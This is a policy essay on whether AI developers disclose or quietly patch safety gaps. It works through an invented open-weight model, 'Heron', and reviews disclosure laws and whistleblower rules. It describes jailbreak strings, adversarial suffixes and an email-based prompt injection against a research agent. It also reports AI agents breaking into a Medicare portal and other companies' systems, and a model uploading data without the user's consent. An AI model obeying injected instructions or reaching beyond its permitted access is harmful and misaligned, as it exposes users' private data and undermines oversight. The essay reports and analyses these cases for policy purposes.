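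The hardest choice is what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Treating a missed deadline as a refusal would let officials suppress a model by doing nothing, while treating it as approval could let a dangerous model go online because a tester fell ill. Congress could let a judge grant one short extension if the agency showed that it had found something worrying. Some of both risks would remain, but the agency could no longer stall without giving a reason.

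This procedure would also address some of the political objections. An official who wanted to punish an unfriendly company would have to present evidence to someone the president can't easily fire. It would provide the independent judges Cruz wants and the appeal the Democratic senators asked for. The Center for American Progress similarly accepts that the executive may need temporary power to restrict models, including open-weight ones, as long as the law provides for disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

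Judges would still have trouble assessing a dispute about fine-tuning or viruses, and might defer to the agency whenever it cited national security. Definite standards are also harder to write for AI than for a parade permit, because testers keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. The agency could publish the level of danger it would not accept while keeping the test questions secret. The framework that officials showed to companies in August would be a poor basis for a compulsory permit because it doesn't define a threshold that a developer could contest.

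## Whether developers disclose safety gaps or patch them quietly

Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented model from the comparison of release rules, sells online access to Heron and has also published its weights. An employee finds that a certain string of characters makes Heron ignore its instructions and reveal any private text it is working with. This is a safety gap, a weakness that lets a model do what its safeguards should prevent. The company blocks the string on its own service the same day. But a hospital that downloaded Heron to answer patients' questions doesn't have the block, so anyone who types the string into its website can read other patients' details.

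If the company tells nobody, it has made a quiet patch, which protects its own customers and leaves the hospital exposed.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models OpenAI released that August, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have replaced the downloaded copies if they had a similar flaw.

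### Whom to tell

Heron's developer can most easily stay silent, because its paying customers are already safe and silence avoids bad publicity. Silence also keeps the string from attackers until one of them finds it. The hospital loses most, because nobody has told it to install the simple filter that would protect it.

The company could instead privately warn the hospital, the cloud companies that run Heron for others, and the makers of popular models built on it. They would have time to add a filter before attackers heard about the string. But the company doesn't know everyone who has the weights, and it is more likely to know a large bank than a small clinic. Private warnings can also leak. If the company warns 200 organisations and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the warning, the chance that at least one will is 87%.

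Public disclosure reaches attackers as well as the small clinic. Organisations that act the same day benefit, but those that miss the news are in more danger than before. Disclosure embarrasses the company, but it helps other developers, because the same string may work on their models.

Coordinated disclosure is probably best for this gap. It means first telling those who can fix or defend against a flaw, then telling the public after an agreed delay. The delay can be short because a filter takes hours to install.

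### When silence pays

Suppose that disclosing the gap would cost the company $10 million in lost customers, legal advice and staff time, while being caught concealing it would cost $30 million in fines, settlements and lost trust. Concealment then has a lower expected cost than disclosure if the chance of discovery is below one in three. Its expected cost is $6 million at a 20% chance of discovery and $15 million at a 50% chance.

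This calculation leaves out the hospital's losses. Unless somebody can make the company pay for the harm, it has no more financial reason to disclose a gap that would cause $80 million of harm to patients than one that would cause none.

Publishing a model's weights makes outsiders more likely to discover a safety gap. They can't find the gap in a closed model once the developer has fixed it, but downloaded copies keep it permanently, and researchers can test them for as long as they like without asking permission or risking a ban. If eight research groups each have an independent 5% chance of finding the gap, there is a 34% chance that at least one will, which is just enough to make disclosure the better choice for the developer.

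However, finding a gap doesn't prove that the developer knew about it. Researchers can get some evidence by comparing the downloaded model with the one on the developer's website. If the string still works on every downloaded copy but suddenly stopped working on the website, the developer probably found the gap. It could still reply that a general filter happened to block the string. If outsiders find the gap 60% of the time but can prove concealment in only half of those cases, the chance of a penalty is 30%. Silence then has an expected cost of $9 million, which again makes it slightly cheaper than disclosure.

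Bigger fines would encourage disclosure. If disclosing a gap costs a developer $10 million, the $1 million maximum under California's SB 53 wouldn't outweigh that even if concealment were certain to be discovered. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion, so a 20% chance of paying it is an expected cost of $60 million. But a regulator can only fine a company for failing to disclose a gap if the law required disclosure. Making disclosure cheaper would also help. Microsoft announces dozens of security flaws in its products on the second Tuesday of every month, and hardly anyone treats this as a scandal.

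### Gaps that nobody can repair

A developer has a much better reason for silence if the gap is a dangerous ability that its testers missed. Suppose Heron's developer filtered virology out of the training data and then published the weights, because beginners using the model completed only five of the ten steps in a safe stand-in for making a virus. A year later, an employee discovers that beginners can complete nine steps if the model is first fine-tuned for a day on easily available data.

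The attacker who has a copy of Heron won't install a fix, and the people in danger have no copy to patch. If the company publishes the method, it gives the attacker instructions for using a model that nobody can recall. Most people can't do much to protect themselves from a new virus, so the usual argument that openness lets people protect themselves is weak.

How much protection secrecy gives depends on how soon someone else would find the same flaw. Two studies from 2017 estimated this for ordinary software. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 6% of a private collection of flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using different data, put yearly rediscovery at 15% to 20%. A secret has an even chance of lasting about eleven years at a steady rate of 6%, but only about three years at 20%. Three years may be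 optimistic for Heron, because AI now makes finding software flaws much faster and thousands of people fine-tune popular open models.

The danger of publishing the method is a good reason to keep it secret, perhaps permanently, but a weaker reason to hide that Heron is more dangerous than the company had said. The company could immediately give the full details to governments and to firms that make DNA to order, so that those firms could look for suspicious orders. It could then say publicly that its original biology result was too low, without explaining how it found out. This would hint to attackers that looking for the method was worth their time, but it would also let cloud companies stop offering the model to strangers and let other developers check their own models for the same problem.

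The company shouldn't decide alone how long the details stay secret, because secrecy also saves it $10 million. It could agree to a disclosure deadline that only an outside body, such as AISI, can extend.

### What software security can teach

Software companies often used to ignore researchers who reported flaws, or threaten to sue them. Researchers responded by setting deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the company fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero usually waits another 30 days so that people can install the update. In July 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without including anything that would help an attacker. AI developers could easily copy that practice.

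Some software companies still patch quietly. In late October 2025 the security company Fortinet released an update to its FortiWeb firewall that fixed a serious flaw, but it didn't announce the flaw until mid-November, when attackers were already using it. Customers had little reason to hurry to install an update that seemed routine. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, so they can learn more from a quiet patch than customers do. This comparison has also become easier, as Epoch AI's researchers showed when they had GLM-5.3 turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

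The comparison with software holds for the hospital, which can install a fix, but not for an attacker with a private copy. A fixed deadline also makes less sense for the virus. The 90-day deadline in software gives the company time to write a patch. If there will never be a patch, the delay should last as long as defenders need to prepare.

A fix to a hosted model also reveals less than a fix to a program on a customer's computer, because attackers can't examine the developer's servers. That makes quiet patching safer for the developer's own customers than it is in ordinary software. Releasing corrected weights reveals more, because an attacker could put thousands of questions to the old and new versions and look at the ones that only the old version answers.

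Model flaws are also often harder to fix completely. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to generate strings of near-nonsense that made the models comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on the hosted services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers told the companies before publishing, and the companies could block the strings in the paper, but the same method could produce any number of new ones. So a developer that finds such a string in its own model has probably found a problem that other models share, and a quiet patch leaves its competitors' users exposed too.

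### Incidents at OpenAI and Meta

The best-documented disclosure delays of 2026 followed incidents in which a model under a company's control did something harmful. They give some idea of how quickly developers share bad news, though none involved a safety gap in published weights.

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

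The email went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. It took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's email reporting it. For the first 55 or so, OpenAI seems not to have noticed what its agent had done, which is a failure of monitoring. It then knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in the Australian government. OpenAI has since said it waited because it wanted to finish investigating, and it accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner. During those 29 days, other attackers could have used the hole in the portal.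 Once OpenAI wrote, Services Australia needed only five days, including a weekend, to confirm the hole.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* already allowed it to share flaws in other people's software with national cybersecurity bodies as well as the software's owner. A message to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber agency, might have got a faster response than one to a public inbox.

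OpenAI was more forthcoming about the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) came out on 26 August with a technical report and an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But Hugging Face had been running its own investigation of the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet, whereas in the Medicare case the victim had noticed nothing. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that companies disclose sooner when others are likely to find out.

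A dispute over a third OpenAI incident, in which the company's agents filled a German wiki, is harder to judge. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks and said nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The claim that they knew rests on two anonymous sources. OpenAI denied to Gizmodo that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, but that doesn't settle when its leaders knew.

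On 5 August, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company. MacCarthy points out that Meta had opened the model to customers on 9 July, nearly four weeks earlier.

It isn't clear when Meta learned about the breach, so those four weeks may not be a delay in disclosure. Irregular, the contractor whose mistake had let the model onto the internet, said the cause was the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed the previous week, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Meta may have checked its own tests only after hearing about Anthropic's, or it may have known earlier and disclosed the breach only once the problem was public. The breach was the third time in recent weeks that an AI model had improperly accessed another company's systems, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during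 testing*.

### OpenAI's promise to report

In September OpenAI set itself deadlines for disclosing safety incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can now flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI promises to report a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, will take longer. OpenAI may publish an early notice of these, but legal, security and disclosure obligations can delay the details.

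The Medicare breach would probably have gone on the slow track, because it involved another organisation. So the new deadlines might not have made OpenAI email Canberra any sooner, although an early notice could have. Some of the six cases that OpenAI published with the framework were old. In one, from October 2025, a model uploaded data to a public file-hosting service without asking the user, and the public heard about it eleven months later.

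The framework is still an improvement, and OpenAI adopted it without being legally required to. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards". But OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is about models that behave in unexpected or concerning ways. Heron's hidden skill at virology isn't misbehaviour, since the model would be doing what an attacker had trained it to do. If OpenAI found something similar in gpt-oss, it could decide that the framework didn't apply.

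### Evidence of quiet patches

There seems to be no documented case of a developer finding a safety gap in a model whose weights it had published, fixing its own service, and keeping the gap secret from people who had the weights. The closest examples all involve hosted products.

The clearest example of a quiet patch is Microsoft's. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, found that Microsoft's Copilot assistant would sometimes summarise a company's file without recording in the audit log that anyone had opened it. A dishonest employee could have used this to read files unnoticed. Microsoft fixed the problem in August but told Korman that it didn't plan to notify customers, reasoning that they didn't need to install anything. Customers still needed to know that their old logs might be incomplete, and they learned it from Korman's blog.

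That summer OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT's research agent that the security company Radware had reported in June. An attacker could hide instructions in an email and make the agent leak private information from the user's inbox. By Radware's account, the flaw was gone by early August, but OpenAI didn't acknowledge it and mark it as resolved until 3 September. Radware then published the details. The delay was more a slow reply than a cover-up, and customers could have done little with earlier notice.

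Outsiders also have to measure some changes in hosted models for themselves. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave two versions of GPT-4 a well-known prompt for getting around safeguards. It worked 78% of the time on the March version and 31% on the June version. Companies constantly fix weaknesses like this, and announcing each one would help attackers. But fixing them quietly becomes a problem when other people are still running the old version, as they always are with published weights.

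The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that quiet patching is rare, because a quiet patch leaves little trace. Few companies have both hosted and published the same powerful model for long, so there may also have been few opportunities for it. Researchers could look for cases by running the same tests every week on a hosted model and its published copy, and asking the developer about any sudden difference.

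### Reports from outsiders

Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI is far behind software in handling flaw reports from outsiders, and they propose a system for reporting flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell. The company may have a reward programme that covers security bugs but not dangerous answers from the model, and its terms of service may let it ban or sue her for testing.

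Under one proposal, researchers would submit a standard report with the system's name, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and a list of who might be harmed. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish researchers who followed agreed rules. A shared centre would pass each report to everyone it concerned, including other developers whose models might have the same flaw.

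A good example of coordinated disclosure came in 2023. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it eventually printed text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. Carlini is one of Longpre's co-authors.

The proposal covers a gap that has not yet hurt anyone. A researcher could report Heron's string the day she found it, and the centre could warn companies that run Heron. For open weights, the centre would be more useful than the promise not to punish researchers, because nobody can ban a researcher from using a model on her own computer. But the proposal mainly helps outsiders report to developers. If an employee of Heron's developer finds the string, the proposal does not require the company to report it.

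### Duties to report

California and the EU require some developers to report problems. The EU duties apply to developers of models with systemic risk, and the deadlines come from the voluntary Code of Practice.

| Duty | What triggers it | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after someone steals or tampers with weights, or after a loss of control; or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
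| EU, serious incidents | Death, serious harm to health, property or rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious security breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office |
| EU, changed risk assessment | Good reason to believe that the developer's case for accepting the risk no longer holds | A reasonable time to revise the assessment, then five business days to send it | The AI Office |

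Most of these duties begin only after something has gone wrong. Under SB 53, Heron's developer would not have to report the string, because nobody has died and the model hasn't deceived the company. It would not have to report the hidden skill at virology either, unless someone used it. New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline to 72 hours from January 2027, but that makes no difference when there is no duty to report. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further by counting the critical failure of a technical control as an incident if it clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. That might well have included Heron's failed filter.

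The EU's rules on serious incidents have a similar limitation. The Next Web observes that even the wiki full of agents didn't fit neatly into the code's categories of security breaches and serious harm. The duty to revise a risk assessment is much more useful here. If a company told the AI Office that its model was safe to publish because beginners could complete only five steps, and then found that they could complete nine, its reason for accepting the risk would no longer hold. It would have to tell the office even if no one had been hurt. But the office could keep the revised report confidential, and the code doesn't require the company to warn a hospital that runs the model.

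An American law could require companies to warn the public directly, but the First Amendment limits such laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that courts have traditionally been lenient about rules requiring businesses to state plain and uncontroversial facts about their products. Judges have recently been stricter. The federal appeals court that covers California upheld a local rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation limits for mobile phones, but courts there have rejected mandatory cancer warnings where scientists disagreed about the risk. In March 2026, a judge refused to block a California law on training data that xAI had challenged, but said the company might eventually win.

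Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require companies to disclose facts rather than contested judgements. A law could require Heron's developer to publish the sentence "a test on 3 March found that this string exposes private text". A law that made the company declare its own model unacceptably dangerous would be harder to defend legally. Sokhansanj and Arnold also note that judges seem warier of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful, as almost any useful notice about a safety gap does.

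### Employees who know

If a company doesn't disclose a safety gap and outsiders don't find it, the public may depend on an employee to reveal it. A whistleblower could also provide proof that the company knew about the gap, which researchers with the weights usually can't.

SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a senior colleague if they reasonably believe their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't protect them if they tell a newspaper. They don't have to wait for harm, so the employee who discovered Heron's skill at virology would probably qualify if her job was safety testing. The employee who found the string probably wouldn't, because the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50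 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it includes breaches that are likely but haven't happened yet. But quietly patching a safety gap may not be a breach. In an open letter in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

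Companies make their own promises too. In its *Raising concerns policy*, OpenAI promises to protect employees from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith, including concerns about safety. This protection applies even when a safety gap has harmed nobody. The company also reminds staff that disagreeing with a decision doesn't by itself mean that something has gone wrong. Under the September framework, an employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule her. But those leaders may be the people who want to keep the case quiet, and a company policy gives her less to rely on in court than a statute does. OpenAI's history is also a reason for caution, because until May 2024 its exit agreements threatened to take away shares that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company.

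### When the committee was wrong

A safety committee can also discover that its verdict was wrong. Suppose Heron's developer had set its red line at eight steps, and its committee approved publication because beginners completed only five. The new result of nine means the committee approved a model it should have kept private. Nobody has been hurt, and the committee can't reverse the release.

Few rules cover what the company should do next. A company that signed the EU code would have to send the AI Office a revised assessment. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company couldn't keep advertising the old result. It is less clear whether it could leave the old model card online and say nothing. According to 程, DeepSeek's December policy commits DeepSeek to monitoring news and research about its published models and to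 accepting reports through a public contact address, but 程 describes no duty to publish a corrected verdict.

A correction would still be useful. Scientific journals can't recall a flawed paper from everyone who has read it, so they leave it online with a retraction notice. A developer could do the same with a model card, giving the old result, the new one and the date it learned of the difference. It could also take down its own download page, ask hosting sites to take down theirs, and tell cloud companies to put stronger filters on the copies they run. None of this would stop a determined attacker, but it would make the model harder for casual users to find and would stop honest businesses from relying on a finding the developer no longer believes.

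The committee's members have reason to hesitate, since they would be announcing their own mistake, and at many companies they are also employees. The developer can make this easier by deciding in advance what would count as a mistake. It could promise in its model card to publish a correction within 15 days if any later test put beginners at eight steps or more. An outside auditor, rather than the committee, could decide whether a new result met that condition.

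Other developers also need the correction. Suppose three of them published models after showing that the models were no better at biology than Heron. If they used the same tests as Heron's developer, they may have missed the same ability and should test again.

A correction could even make the next release easier to justify. Under a standard that compares a new model with those already released, a new model that also takes beginners through nine steps would appear to add no risk. A developer that uses such comparisons should leave out any model whose maker has withdrawn its approval, at least for dangers like epidemics, where someone could still use the second model to cause harm.
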